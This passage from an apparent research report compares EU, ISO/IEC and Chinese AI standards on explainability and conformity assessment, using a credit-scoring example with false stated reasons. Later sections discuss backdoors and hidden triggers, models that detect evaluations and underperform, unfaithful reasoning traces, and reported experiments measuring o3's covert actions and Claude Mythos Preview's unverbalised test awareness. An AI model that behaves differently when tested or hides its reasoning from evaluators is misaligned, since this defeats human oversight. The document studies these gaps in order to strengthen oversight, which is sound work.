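Deletion tests have a different weakness. A photograph with missing pixels looks unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's score may fall even if those pixels were unimportant. To address this, Hooker and colleagues removed the supposedly important pixels, retrained the networks on the altered images and measured their accuracy again. But a retrained network may learn to rely on the pixels that remain, so the result depends on the new network as well as the old one.

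A dishonest developer can also exploit how these methods work. Slack and colleagues built a wrapper around a classifier that left its decisions on real data unchanged but altered its response to the artificial copies that tools such as LIME create. A lender could decide real applications by postcode and artificial ones by income, and LIME would then attribute the decisions to income. Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a developer can approximate an unfair model with interpretable models that look much fairer, a practice known as fairwashing. An auditor who accepts the developer's own test results could therefore be misled, however precise the measure.

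Most of these experiments date from before 2021, and later work has produced new proposals but little agreement. *In Terms of Explainability*, from August 2026, reports a proposal to divide explainability into increasing levels, with a metric for measuring a system at each level. The evaluations covered in the June 2026 review *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* focused mainly on characteristics such as readability, coherence, comprehensiveness and similarity to a baseline, with fidelity and faithfulness among the additional metrics. Many researchers preferred measures that a computer could calculate, because studies with people take time and money.

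The choice of measure matters more when a language model writes the explanation, because language models are good at writing readable, coherent text whether or not it is true. One system in the review used a language model to explain itself, and its developers evaluated the text's readability and coherence. A model that decides by postcode could write a clear, coherent paragraph attributing its decision to income, so a separate test is needed to check whether its written reasoning matches its computation.

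### Whether explanations help people decide

Experiments on how people use explanations have produced mixed results. Anderson and colleagues showed people without AI training how a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, chose its actions. Participants saw saliency maps, bars that broke down the rewards the agent expected, both, or neither. Overall, those who saw both understood the agent most accurately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict a model's estimates of house prices. Phillips and colleagues report that, in this study, a less transparent model could be easier to predict than a more transparent one, perhaps because too much information overwhelmed people.

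The two results are compatible because both the task and the amount of information differed. They suggest that more explanation is not necessarily better, so a standard would have to specify a test with the intended users.

The June 2026 review found that participants in such tests typically perform a task twice, once with explanations and once without. Suppose officers judge 50 loan files without explanations and get 35 right, then judge 50 more with explanations and get 40 right. The improvement from 70% to 80% might be due to the explanations or to practice. If half the officers see the explanations first, researchers can separate the two effects.

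Other studies measure people's reactions, which are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* lists measures such as how useful people find explanations, how often they open them and how long they spend on them. It also describes a study of whether expert programmers would want a certain kind of explanation when working with code-writing models. An officer who spends two minutes on an explanation may be checking it carefully or may be confused by it. Her interest in the explanation or satisfaction with it doesn't show that she makes better decisions.

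Human explanations would be a poor baseline for a pass mark. Phillips and colleagues conclude from psychological research that people's explanations of their own judgements are largely unreliable. They also cite a study which found that most types of explanation that forensic scientists give to juries are misleading or confusing. It is reasonable to demand a stricter check of machines because an auditor can rerun a credit model with a different income and see what happens, whereas a loan officer cannot judge the same file again as if she had never seen it.

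### Writing a pass mark for one purpose

A rough measure of explanation quality may still be possible for a particular use, even without a general one. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) calls for quantifiable metrics alongside human evaluation, and notes that different fields may need different metrics. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) takes this approach, starting from what different stakeholders need. Buyers could use its scoresheet to compare candidate systems.

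Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, use expert judgements to give explanation methods that work with any type of model a rough score for compliance with the AI Act. The score can help a vendor discard unsuitable methods early. It cannot show that a suitable method has given a true explanation of a particular system, so the explanations themselves would also need testing.

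For letters that tell refused applicants what to change, such a test could be simple. The auditor makes the suggested change in each application and reruns the model. The letters might pass if at least 190 of 200 randomly chosen refusals become approvals. In the postcode example, the advice to earn more would succeed in none of the 200 cases, so the explanation with a behavioural accuracy of 95% would score zero. The auditor can run this test without a complete theory of explanation, and persuasive writing would not help the bank pass it.

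Even if 190 of the 200 letters pass the test, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 91% and 97%, so the standard would have to specify the sample size as well as the pass mark. A letter might also give advice that works but leave out another cause of the decision, such as a postcode rule that sets a higher income threshold in poor districts. Because the test only shows whether the applicant can act on the letter, a regulator would need to compare districts to find out whether the model treats her fairly.

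Someone also has to decide whether 95% is the right threshold. At that level, up to one applicant in 20 could follow the bank's advice and be refused again, and no experiment can show whether this is acceptable. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* notes that European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of values. A committee could still define the test and let the authority responsible for each sector set the threshold. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese standards set thresholds by use. They would put explainability first in consumer lending, even if predictions became somewhat less accurate, but would tolerate a more opaque model for forecasting asset prices.

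## Who checks compliance, and what the checks can establish

The test of 200 refusal letters would protect applicants only if someone had to run it and a bank that failed it had to change its letters. Explainability clauses rarely make clear who checks compliance or what counts as failing.

Conformity assessment can apply to products, processes, organisations, people and claims, according to the draft European quality management standard for AI, EN 18286, which CEN members received for comment in October 2025. Checking a software vendor's procedures can establish that its staff tested a network before selling it, while checking the network can establish how it scored particular applicants. To establish that an explanation is true, someone has to treat it as a claim and test it against the network.

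### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act has two assessment procedures of its own for high-risk systems. Under internal control, the provider assesses itself. Under the other procedure, a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, examines the provider's quality management and documentation. The AI Act's *Article 43* assigns systems to these procedures mainly by their use:

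| System | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems whose provider has not done so, or for which neither exists | Notified body |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | Internal control |
| Products under the EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added |

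A credit-scoring vendor does not need an outside assessor, even if it follows none of the standards. If a biometric system needs outside assessment and is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority, which supervises products on sale, assesses it instead of a notified body.

Some product safety laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Article 43 allows this for a product containing high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements, including Articles 13 and 14.

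Internal control has three steps, which the AI Act's *Annex VI* sets out in a few lines:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the technical requirements.
3. It verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. It keeps the documentation for the authorities but does not need their approval before selling. Annex VI requires no new test, and in the second step the provider reads its own documents. An honest provider can still find a fault this way, but outsiders see the evidence only if an authority later asks for it.

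Annex VII of the AI Act gives a notified body more evidence to assess. The provider submits its quality management procedures and the documentation for each system. Where necessary, the body gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand more evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters. It then issues a certificate or gives detailed reasons for refusing one.

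The power to run tests matters most for checking explanations. Suppose a face recognition system reports that two photographs match because of the shape of the eyes. An assessor could test this without access to the model's parameters by covering the eyes and checking whether the system still reports a match. But the assessor has to decide whether such a test is adequate, and Article 13 requires only that deployers be able to interpret the output, which they might manage without knowing what role the eyes played.

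A provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The draft of EN 18286 follows the Act in defining this as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a provider planned monthly retraining from the start, it may never need a new assessment, even though retraining can change which inputs a network relies on.

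### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

When the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. A provider that follows a standard on logging, for example, gains no presumption that its instructions for use comply. According to the European Commission, each cited standard has an annex that matches the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses.

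EN 18286:2026 was the first standard the Commission cited for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation, in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents it as a clearer way to show conformity with the Act, especially Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

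The annex that maps EN 18286 to the Act is Annex ZA. The contents list of the October 2025 draft gives it about two pages, and the public sample of the draft includes only its title. However, clause 4.4, which is in the sample, shows how the draft treats Articles 13 and 14. A provider must have a strategy for complying with the Act. For quality management, it follows EN 18286 itself. For transparency, human oversight and the other technical requirements, it chooses one or more of these:

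- harmonised standards that the Commission has cited
- common specifications
- other standards
- other technical specifications or solutions

The last option includes methods that the provider develops itself. In the draft's example, a maker of fall detectors bases its own technical solution on a detailed risk assessment. A credit-scoring vendor could likewise design its own way of explaining scores and its own test of whether officers understand the explanations. This is lawful, but it carries no presumption of conformity, so the vendor must be able to defend its choice.

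As of early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC had not finished the planned standards on Article 13 or 14, so the Commission could not have cited them.

A vendor may truthfully advertise that it follows the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, but a buyer could easily misread this claim, which concerns how the vendor manages its work. The draft defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements, and notes that this differs from the definition in ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which includes customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, explanations that loan officers find useless are a quality problem only to the extent that the law requires better ones.

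### The fallback and the missing standard

If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41. These are technical rules that it issues itself, and following them also creates a presumption of conformity. A provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission could use this power to write a test of whether deployers interpret outputs correctly, but it would have to choose a method and threshold, which standards committees have so far left open.

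A planned standard, prEN 18285, covers conformity assessment. According to DIN's project entry, it includes both internal control and assessment with a notified body, and is meant for providers preparing for or carrying out an assessment. It could make self-assessment stricter, for instance by specifying what evidence a provider needs to conclude that its documentation satisfies Article 13. Work began in October 2024, and *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, still listed the standard as under development in July 2026.

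There is also a shortage of institutions to check compliance. When the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules, one reason they gave was slow progress in setting up national governance and conformity assessment frameworks. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may temporarily assess the AI in those products too, if they meet certain conditions. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

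### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC write standards but do not certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 hires a certification body. A national accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany or UKAS in the United Kingdom, can check that the certification body is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for certification bodies, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those that audit and certify AI management systems.

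Under those general rules, the first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the main documents and judges whether the company is ready for stage 2. For ISO/IEC 42001, the documents include the scope of the management system, the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has adopted or excluded. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. The company must correct any serious failure before it can receive the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

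A company can fail such an audit. If it has promised to test every new version of its network before use but cannot produce a test report for one of them, the auditor would record a nonconformity, however well that version works. False explanations alone would not lead to a nonconformity. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control requiring the organisation to define how it verifies and validates its systems and to specify criteria, but the organisation chooses the criteria. The auditor can therefore ask for test results on explanations only if the chosen criteria cover them, for example by requiring that explanations name the real cause of a decision.

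An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also has no special status under the AI Act and does not by itself bring the presumption of conformity. An annex to the draft of EN 18286 maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, which should help a certified company reuse its procedures.

TS 6254, the specification on explainability, offers even less to certify because it is only guidance. A consultant could confirm that a bank used the specification's taxonomy to choose an explanation method, but a bank that ignored the taxonomy would not have broken any rule. Someone would have to turn the guidance into requirements before a certification scheme could use it.

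Two international projects could make such schemes easier to write. ISO/IEC DIS 42007 is a draft framework for developing certification and other conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, which ISO lists as open to comments from its members. ISO/IEC proposal NP 26741 concerns how to describe an AI system as an object of conformity assessment. Both focus on AI systems, whereas certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's AI management system. A scheme for systems could require an auditor to rerun a model and compare the results with the model's explanations, although neither project's scope statement includes this.

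### Filing and testing in China

China combines company self-assessment with review by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. These checks apply mainly to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

Algorithm filing is the older of the two main procedures. Under the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, the provider of such a service must file within ten working days of starting it. The provider states its name, the form of the service, the field of application and the type of algorithm, and submits a self-assessment report and the text it intends to publish. If the file is complete, the CAC has 30 working days to register it and issue a number. An official can reject a file that omits the algorithm's purpose, but a plausible general description can pass without anyone comparing it with the algorithm's individual decisions.

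A generative AI service with the same potential influence also needs a security assessment. The provider can do this itself or hire another organisation. The provincial office of the CAC reviews the results, can test the model with its own questions, and passes the file to the national office. An application that only calls a model that has already completed this procedure can use a simpler registration with the local office.

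The national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, supplies the numbers for the security assessment. Its main sampling rules and pass rates are:

| What assessors sample | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keywords or classification models | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Generated answers | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
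| Questions the model should refuse | 300 test questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 test questions | At most 5% refused |

These tests are easier to fail than any provision on explanations in the European or ISO/IEC texts. A model whose answers are acceptable 88% of the time has only about a 3% chance of giving at least 900 acceptable answers in a random sample of 1,000. The test in the last row prevents a provider from passing by making its model refuse every difficult question.

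The tests are much less likely to catch rare behaviour. Suppose a hidden trigger causes harmful advice in one of every 10,000 questions. A random sample of 1,000 questions has less than a one in ten chance of including the trigger, and one bad answer would not fail the model. The separate duty to inspect for backdoors covers this risk, but the standard does not set a detection rate.

Assessors base every pass rate on whether answers contain content such as discrimination, infringement of someone's rights or political material that the authorities forbid. They do not ask the model why it gave an answer and then check the reason. They could use the same sampling method to test explanations by taking 1,000 of them, changing the cause that each one names and counting how many outputs change.

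### One credit-scoring system on the three routes

Suppose a vendor's network relies heavily on postcodes, but a separate tool prints a reason beside each score, and that reason is nearly always the applicant's debts. Lowering the debts in 200 refused applications would reverse 8 of the refusals, while changing only the postcodes would reverse 120. An analyst could run this test without access to the network's weights, but she would need permission to submit altered applications. Whether anyone discovers that the reasons are false therefore depends on whether someone has a duty or a motive to run the test.

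In the EU, the vendor completes internal control before selling the system to a bank. Under the ISO/IEC standards, the bank seeks certification for how it manages the system. In China, the scoring network probably needs no filing, because it produces numbers for bank staff. If the bank adds a chatbot to its lending app to tell applicants why it refused them, the chatbot probably does need a filing, because it serves the public.

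| Step | Evidence | Who inspects it | Would the false reasons come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: quality management | Procedures, responsibilities, records | Vendor | No |
| EU: technical documentation | General logic, test results, instructions for use | Vendor | Only if the vendor chose to test the reasons |
| EU: consistency check | Design records, monitoring plan | Vendor | No |
| EU: supervision after sale | Complaints, documentation, possibly new tests | Financial supervisor | Possibly |
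| ISO/IEC: stage 1 | Policy, risk assessment, list of controls | Certification body | No |
| ISO/IEC: stage 2 | Interviews, sampled records | Certification body | Only if the bank's own criteria cover it |
| ISO/IEC: surveillance | Changes, complaints, corrections | Certification body | Possibly |
| China: review before use | Model documents and explanations | Bank | Depends on the bank's method |
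| China: algorithm filing | Self-assessment report, general description | CAC | No |
| China: security assessment | Training data, answers, refusals | Provider or a firm it hires, then CAC | No |
| China: inspection | Data sources, labelling rules, algorithm mechanism | Authorities | Possibly |

In the EU, the vendor's compliance officer has the best opportunity to check compliance. Her file shows that the tool's reasons predict the network's decisions in 95% of cases and that loan officers in a trial understood those reasons. She compares this evidence with Article 13 and concludes that deployers can interpret the output. A careful, honest officer could reach this conclusion because none of the cited standards contains a criterion that the tool fails.

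The ISO/IEC auditor might check 10 of the bank's 300 refusals from the past quarter. Each file contains a reason, an officer's name and a date, as the bank's procedure requires, so all 10 pass. She could read all 300 files and reach the same result, because she compares each letter only with the bank's procedure and never with the network.

Of the Chinese, European and ISO/IEC documents, only China's 2024 rule for financial institutions specifically calls for a check of explainability in this case. The result depends on the method the bank chooses. The tool would pass a test of agreement but fail if the bank changed the debts and reran the network.

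The chatbot then goes through the security assessment. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 test questions ask about a refused loan, and each time the chatbot says the reason was debt. The assessors accept all 40 answers because they are polite, lawful and free of discriminatory language, but the test does not cover the scores, which are discriminatory.

A financial supervisor in Europe or an inspector in China could still catch the problem later by rerunning altered applications, if something made them suspicious. The most likely trigger is a complaint from someone who paid off her debts, applied again from the same address and was refused again. By then, the bank may have sent thousands of similar letters.

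### The case for checking processes

Most of these checks examine how a company works and only indirectly what its system does. There is a good case for this, because auditors will agree on whether a test report exists, while laboratories may reach different figures for how much a network depends on postcodes. A company that could lose its certificate or market access is entitled to a result that does not depend on who assesses it.

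Cost is another reason. Suppose a vendor serves 20 banks and retrains its network for each of them every month. Testing with 30 loan officers at each bank after every retraining would require 7,200 sessions a year. An audit can instead establish whether the vendor has a sound rule for deciding when to test again, and whether it follows that rule. One quality management system can cover many AI systems, and the draft of EN 18286 allows a provider to adapt its procedures to its size.

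Checking processes also makes it clear who is responsible. A provider that signs the EU declaration cannot claim that nobody was in charge of human oversight. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of a provider's main duties. A laboratory test, by contrast, shows how one version performed on one day. It does not ensure that anyone will read complaints or withdraw a faulty update.

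A good process can expose a false explanation that no test was designed to catch. Draft EN 18286 defines a complaint as a statement that a system breaks the rules or has caused harm, and a corrective action as one that eliminates the cause of a nonconformity. When the woman who paid off her debts complains, a vendor that follows these definitions has to find out why the network refused her again. Its engineers would rerun her application and discover the effect of the postcode.

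This works only if the vendor regards the false reason as a nonconformity. If the law requires only that officers can interpret the score, the vendor may conclude that the system worked as documented and close the case. A notified body would be more independent but would apply the same requirement, so it would not necessarily do better. For credit scoring, a clause requiring providers to test whether the reasons they supply are true would therefore probably achieve more than switching to outside assessors. The draft defines verification as confirming, through objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled, so a provider relying on such a clause would have to keep test results, and an authority could ask to see them.

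## What the clauses say about a model's internal mechanisms

A credit-scoring vendor that attributes a score to an applicant's debts when its network relies on postcodes would fail any clause requiring it to show that the reasons it gives are true. Whether such a clause exists depends on what counts as one.

### The test and the result

A clause counts as a requirement about internal mechanisms only if it obliges someone to do at least one of two things:

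- examine a model's weights or activations
- show that a stated reason caused the model's behaviour

The test is lenient, since the vendor could meet the second condition by rerunning altered applications through the network, without examining its internals. A text that only mentions a suitable method or calls for research fails, but the last column of the table records it.

| Document | Basis | Duty to examine weights or activations | Duty to show that a reason caused the behaviour | Suitable methods or research |
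|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 6254 | Draft definitions, contents list | None (guidance) | None (guidance) | Headings on ablation and global post-hoc methods |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Public sample | None | None | Headings on a model's internal functioning |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published text | None | None | Guidance on explaining how data determines output |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Sample of the draft | None in the sample | None in the sample | Logs from which analysts can reconstruct how a system functioned |
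| prEN 18229-2, transparency | Scope statement | None in the scope | None in the scope | None in the scope |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Contents list | No heading | No heading | Heading on "interpretation tools" |
| EN 18286, quality management | Sample of the 2025 draft | None in the sample | None in the sample | Providers may choose their own technical solutions |
| GB/T 45654, generative AI | Published text | None, though providers must look for backdoors | None | Ways to remove a backdoor |
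| GB/T 45288.2, large models | Contents list | No heading | No heading | None in the headings |
| TC260 framework, version 1.0 | Published text | None (not binding) | None (not binding) | Recommends accurate explanations of internal structure and reasoning |
| 2026 metrology guideline | News reports | None reported | None reported | Research on monitoring and characterising internal states |

None of these documents, in its public text, imposes a duty concerning a model's internal mechanisms. This finding is firm for ISO/IEC 42001, GB/T 45654 and version 1.0 of the TC260 framework. It is weaker for the European standards, where a paragraph under an ordinary heading could still contain such a duty. For TS 6254, the wording of the later clauses matters less, because the document is only guidance. Parts 4 and 5 of prEN 18229, on accuracy and robustness, are too new to assess.

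### The closest cases in China and in EU law

GB/T 45654's requirement to look for backdoors comes closest to requiring providers to examine a model's weights or activations, but they can comply by trying possible triggers and reading the model's answers. The clause would cover internal mechanisms if it required providers to compare the model's activations on ordinary and suspicious inputs.

TC260's framework comes closest to requiring explanations that give the true reasons for a system's results, since it recommends that they accurately reflect how the system produces those results. A binding standard that adopted this recommendation and added a way to check the explanations' accuracy would require true reasons.

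The metrology guideline is the only Chinese text to treat internal states as something to measure. Dai reports that it pairs research on monitoring these states with a plan to establish measurement standards for reliable, safe and trustworthy AI. Such standards would be a reference for laboratories and wouldn't oblige a company to examine anything, but a later rule could rely on them.

In the EU, a notified body's last-resort access to a model's parameters is a power to look, which it may never use.

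### How far TS 6254 overlaps with mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also use ablation, which TS 6254 lists among its methods of empirical analysis. Suppose they find 40 units in the bank's network that are unusually active for applicants from poor districts. They set these units to zero and rerun 1,000 applications, and 90 decisions change. The units evidently affect decisions, but they could be carrying information about postcodes or some general signal that the later layers need to function.

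The researchers test whether the 40 units carry most of the postcode's effect. They take 120 refusals that become approvals when only the postcode changes, run each application with the new postcode, and record the units' activity. Then they rerun the original application and insert the recorded activity into only those units. If 110 of the 120 refusals become approvals, the units probably carry most of the effect. As a check, the researchers insert activity recorded after changing an irrelevant entry, such as the applicant's phone number. This should reverse almost none of the refusals.

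The heading "Ablation" could cover the first experiment and perhaps the second. The March 2025 ISO/IEC draft has about one page on ablation and about five on global post-hoc methods. The heading does not show whether the committee meant removing an input, a whole module or a few units deep in a network.

The overlap with global methods comes mostly from how those methods are defined. ISO/IEC's example of a global explanation is a list of rules or features that determine a model's outputs. A tested account of the 40 units could be part of such an explanation, but so could a decision tree that only imitates the network's outputs.

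The vocabulary of TS 6254 allows for findings about mechanisms. A step in the decision process can count as a cause, and ISO/IEC notes that this process may be implicit in the model. A rationale could therefore be that the network estimates a district's risk from its postcode and lowers the score accordingly. A developer could present research on internal mechanisms as an application of TS 6254, although the specification does not direct anyone to do that research.

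The draft's abbreviations include convolutional neural networks and computer vision, but not large language models. This is weak evidence that the committee mainly had an earlier generation of systems in mind.

### Whether "interpretation tools" could cover it

In Europe, mechanistic interpretability could best fit under clause 5.6 of the draft on human oversight. DIN lists this clause under the heading "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", a phrase that comes from Article 14 of the AI Act.

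A tool based on the model's internal mechanisms could qualify. The vendor might train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input, to detect when a score depends mainly on the postcode. The loan officer would then see a warning beside the score. The warning would help her interpret the output, so the vendor could reasonably call the probe an interpretation tool. A chart of Shapley values would qualify just as easily, and a table of error rates might too.

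The subheadings refer to support for the "designated persons" who carry out the oversight. A study of the network's circuits that only the vendor's engineers could follow would therefore probably not meet the requirement, however much it revealed.

Definitions borrowed from international standards could make the phrase even weaker. The European Commission wants the European standards to base their terminology on international terms as far as possible, if those terms fit the purpose of the Act. The draft of TS 6254 defines an interpretation as the result of a person understanding a rationale or a justification. Under that definition, a tool that gave officers a plausible justification would support interpretation even if the justification had no effect on the score. The committee can avoid this by defining the term more strictly in the draft on human oversight, which has its own section of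 definitions.

### Why general-purpose models fall outside the standards

The European standardisation request covers high-risk systems, and the European Commission wants the standards to focus primarily on the hazards specific to them. Many of these systems do one job, such as scoring loans. A network that does only that can be unfair or wrong, but it has little opportunity to conceal a plan. The alignment questions are most serious for general-purpose models that write their own reasoning, use tools and carry out long tasks. The AI Act regulates these models separately.

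The division also means that the company required to explain a system may be unable to investigate the model inside it. Suppose a vendor builds a loan assistant on another company's language model. The vendor is the provider of a high-risk system and would follow the prEN 18229 series. But it can access the model only through a programming interface, so for the vendor the model is a closed box in ISO/IEC's sense. The model's developer can examine the activations, but the standards for high-risk systems are not addressed to it.

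The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the planned publication of the logging standard. If the Commission extends or replaces the request, it could add general-purpose models to its scope.

### What the Code of Practice requires

For now, the main European text on the most advanced of these models is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is a voluntary code rather than a standard. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups for its chapter on safety and security. That chapter is relevant only to what the Commission calls a "small number of providers", whose models pose systemic risk. By the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that providers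 may demonstrate compliance by other methods, and that the Commission will begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

The word "interpretability" does not appear in the chapter. "Explainability" appears once, in a list of potential sources of systemic risk, as "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency". Companies use the list to identify risks, so the entry does not itself require them to explain anything.

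Appendix 3.4 goes further by requiring that teams evaluating a model have adequate access to it, including, "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". (Gradients show how a small change inside the model would affect a result, and logits are the raw scores from which a language model picks its next word.) The glossary says that "including" introduces a minimum and that "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The company must therefore supply activations if an evaluation needs them. Appendix 3.5 extends the same access to qualified outside evaluators.

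However, the duty to provide access does not require anyone to examine what that access reveals, and a company can conclude that its evaluations do not need activations. Once a model is on the market, companies must give outside evaluators access to its chains of thought (the working notes it writes before answering) and to a version with fewer safeguards, but not to its activations.

Another provision could require evaluators to use their access to examine a model's internal mechanisms. Evaluators must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise the risk of a model deceiving them during the evaluation. The European Commission's code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, while the request for standards on high-risk systems uses the phrase to mean only accepted good practice. The code could therefore require signatories to use a new method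 of reading activations years before a standards committee had to consider it.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that the state of the art already includes such methods. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, wants official guidelines to specify that evaluators receive intermediate activations, and it would be one of the evaluators to benefit. A few months before the code was final, Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) made a similar case for outside evaluations that examine model internals.

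The code also requires companies to investigate the causes of serious incidents. Their reports must include a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that "contributed to their generation". For example, if a model working as a network administrator shuts down a hospital's computers, its developer has to investigate why it issued the command. This requirement nearly meets the condition of showing what caused the behaviour, but the developer only has to report to the best of its knowledge. It could name the user's instruction and a failed filter as the factors without establishing how the model produced the command.

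Read strictly, the code does not pass the test either. But signatories agree to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. On that reading, a company might have to examine its model's activations if no other method could show whether the model was deceiving evaluators. The AI Office, the Commission department that receives the companies' reports, could settle this by issuing guidance.

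### Which documents address the alignment questions

Among the Chinese, European and ISO/IEC texts, only TC260's framework recommends that the reason given for a model's output be its real cause. The Code of Practice covers the reasoning that models write down, and gives "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" as an example of an undesirable tendency that companies might reduce by filtering training data. It also suggests that evaluations can be more valid if the traces are representative of the model's "inner workings" and "legible by evaluators". Under the Code, companies should tell the AI Office about changes that affect their safeguards, such as the chain of thought becoming "less legible by humans".

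A reasoning trace can be legible without accurately showing how the model reached its answer. A representative trace would have to be accurate in this way, but the code lists such traces as only one of many ways to show that an evaluation is sound. A company can therefore choose other ways and never test whether its model's written reasoning is accurate.

The public texts of the ISO/IEC and European standards contain nothing specific on whether a model pursues a hidden aim. GB/T 45654 covers a narrow form of the problem, a planted backdoor. TC260's framework lists AI that seeks control as a risk, but responds with emergency management.

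The code is more direct, listing misalignment with human intent, deception and power-seeking among the model tendencies that can create systemic risk. Every signatory must assess the risk of losing control of its model. Companies must also describe the limitations of their safety measures, for example that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. Companies must base the tiers they use to decide whether a risk is acceptable on the model's capabilities, but including measures of its tendencies is optional. A company can therefore rate a model as acceptable largely because it is too weak to do much harm, without determining its goals.

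The Code of Practice lists a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated" as a potential source of risk, and its definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. The European draft's test for automation bias examines the people who use a system, not whether the system behaves differently when tested.

The standards do not require evidence from experiments in which researchers change a model's stated reasoning and measure the effect on its behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI ran such an experiment on OpenAI's model o3 by editing its written reasoning. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

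Editing a model's written reasoning cannot reveal a suspicion of being tested that the model never writes down. Anthropic looked for signs of unwritten suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview's activations, using probes and a tool that translates activations into words. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found such signs 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned a possible test 0.8% of the time. An evaluator with access only to the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases. The case for making activation readings compulsory depends partly on how far they should be trusted.

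Most of the documents use measures of performance to address whether a model's good behaviour will carry over to new situations. The European request includes accuracy and robustness, GB/T 45654 sets pass rates for sampled answers, and ISO/IEC 42001 has organisations monitor their systems in use. The code requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the tests. A company might show this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world and how varied the tests were.

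None of these provisions concerns what rule the model has learned. More varied tests reduce the chance that a model behaves well only in cases like the ones tested, but they cannot cover a situation nobody has thought of.

### New work items on large models

ISO/IEC's newer work on language models mainly concerns evaluation and vocabulary. The *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2026), numbered 26200, is to cover testing methods, performance criteria, bias and risk management. A committee could meet all these aims by studying only a model's outputs. In December 2025, ISO/IEC listed the standard as a new proposal whose vote had closed, but by late January 2026 it was a preliminary item, meaning the committee had not yet approved it as a full project.

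A draft amendment to the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, adds terms for generative AI and defines a generative AI system by its aim of producing new content (ISO/IEC, 2025). The amendment gives committees a shared name for these systems but does not require anyone to examine them. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2026) lists TS 6254, which covers explainability, among the subcommittee's recent accomplishments.

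A notice from the Standardization Administration of China, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), orders work on 29 mandatory national standards, including one on basic safety requirements for AI agent applications. Agents act on their own over many steps, so hidden aims and behaviour in unfamiliar situations matter more for them than for a chatbot that only answers questions. The standard's title could cover anything from an emergency stop button to inspecting the model's internal states. Because the standard will be mandatory, a clause on internal states would bind every company within its scope, unlike any provision in TS 6254 or the Code of Practice.

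## Whether standards should require evidence about internal mechanisms

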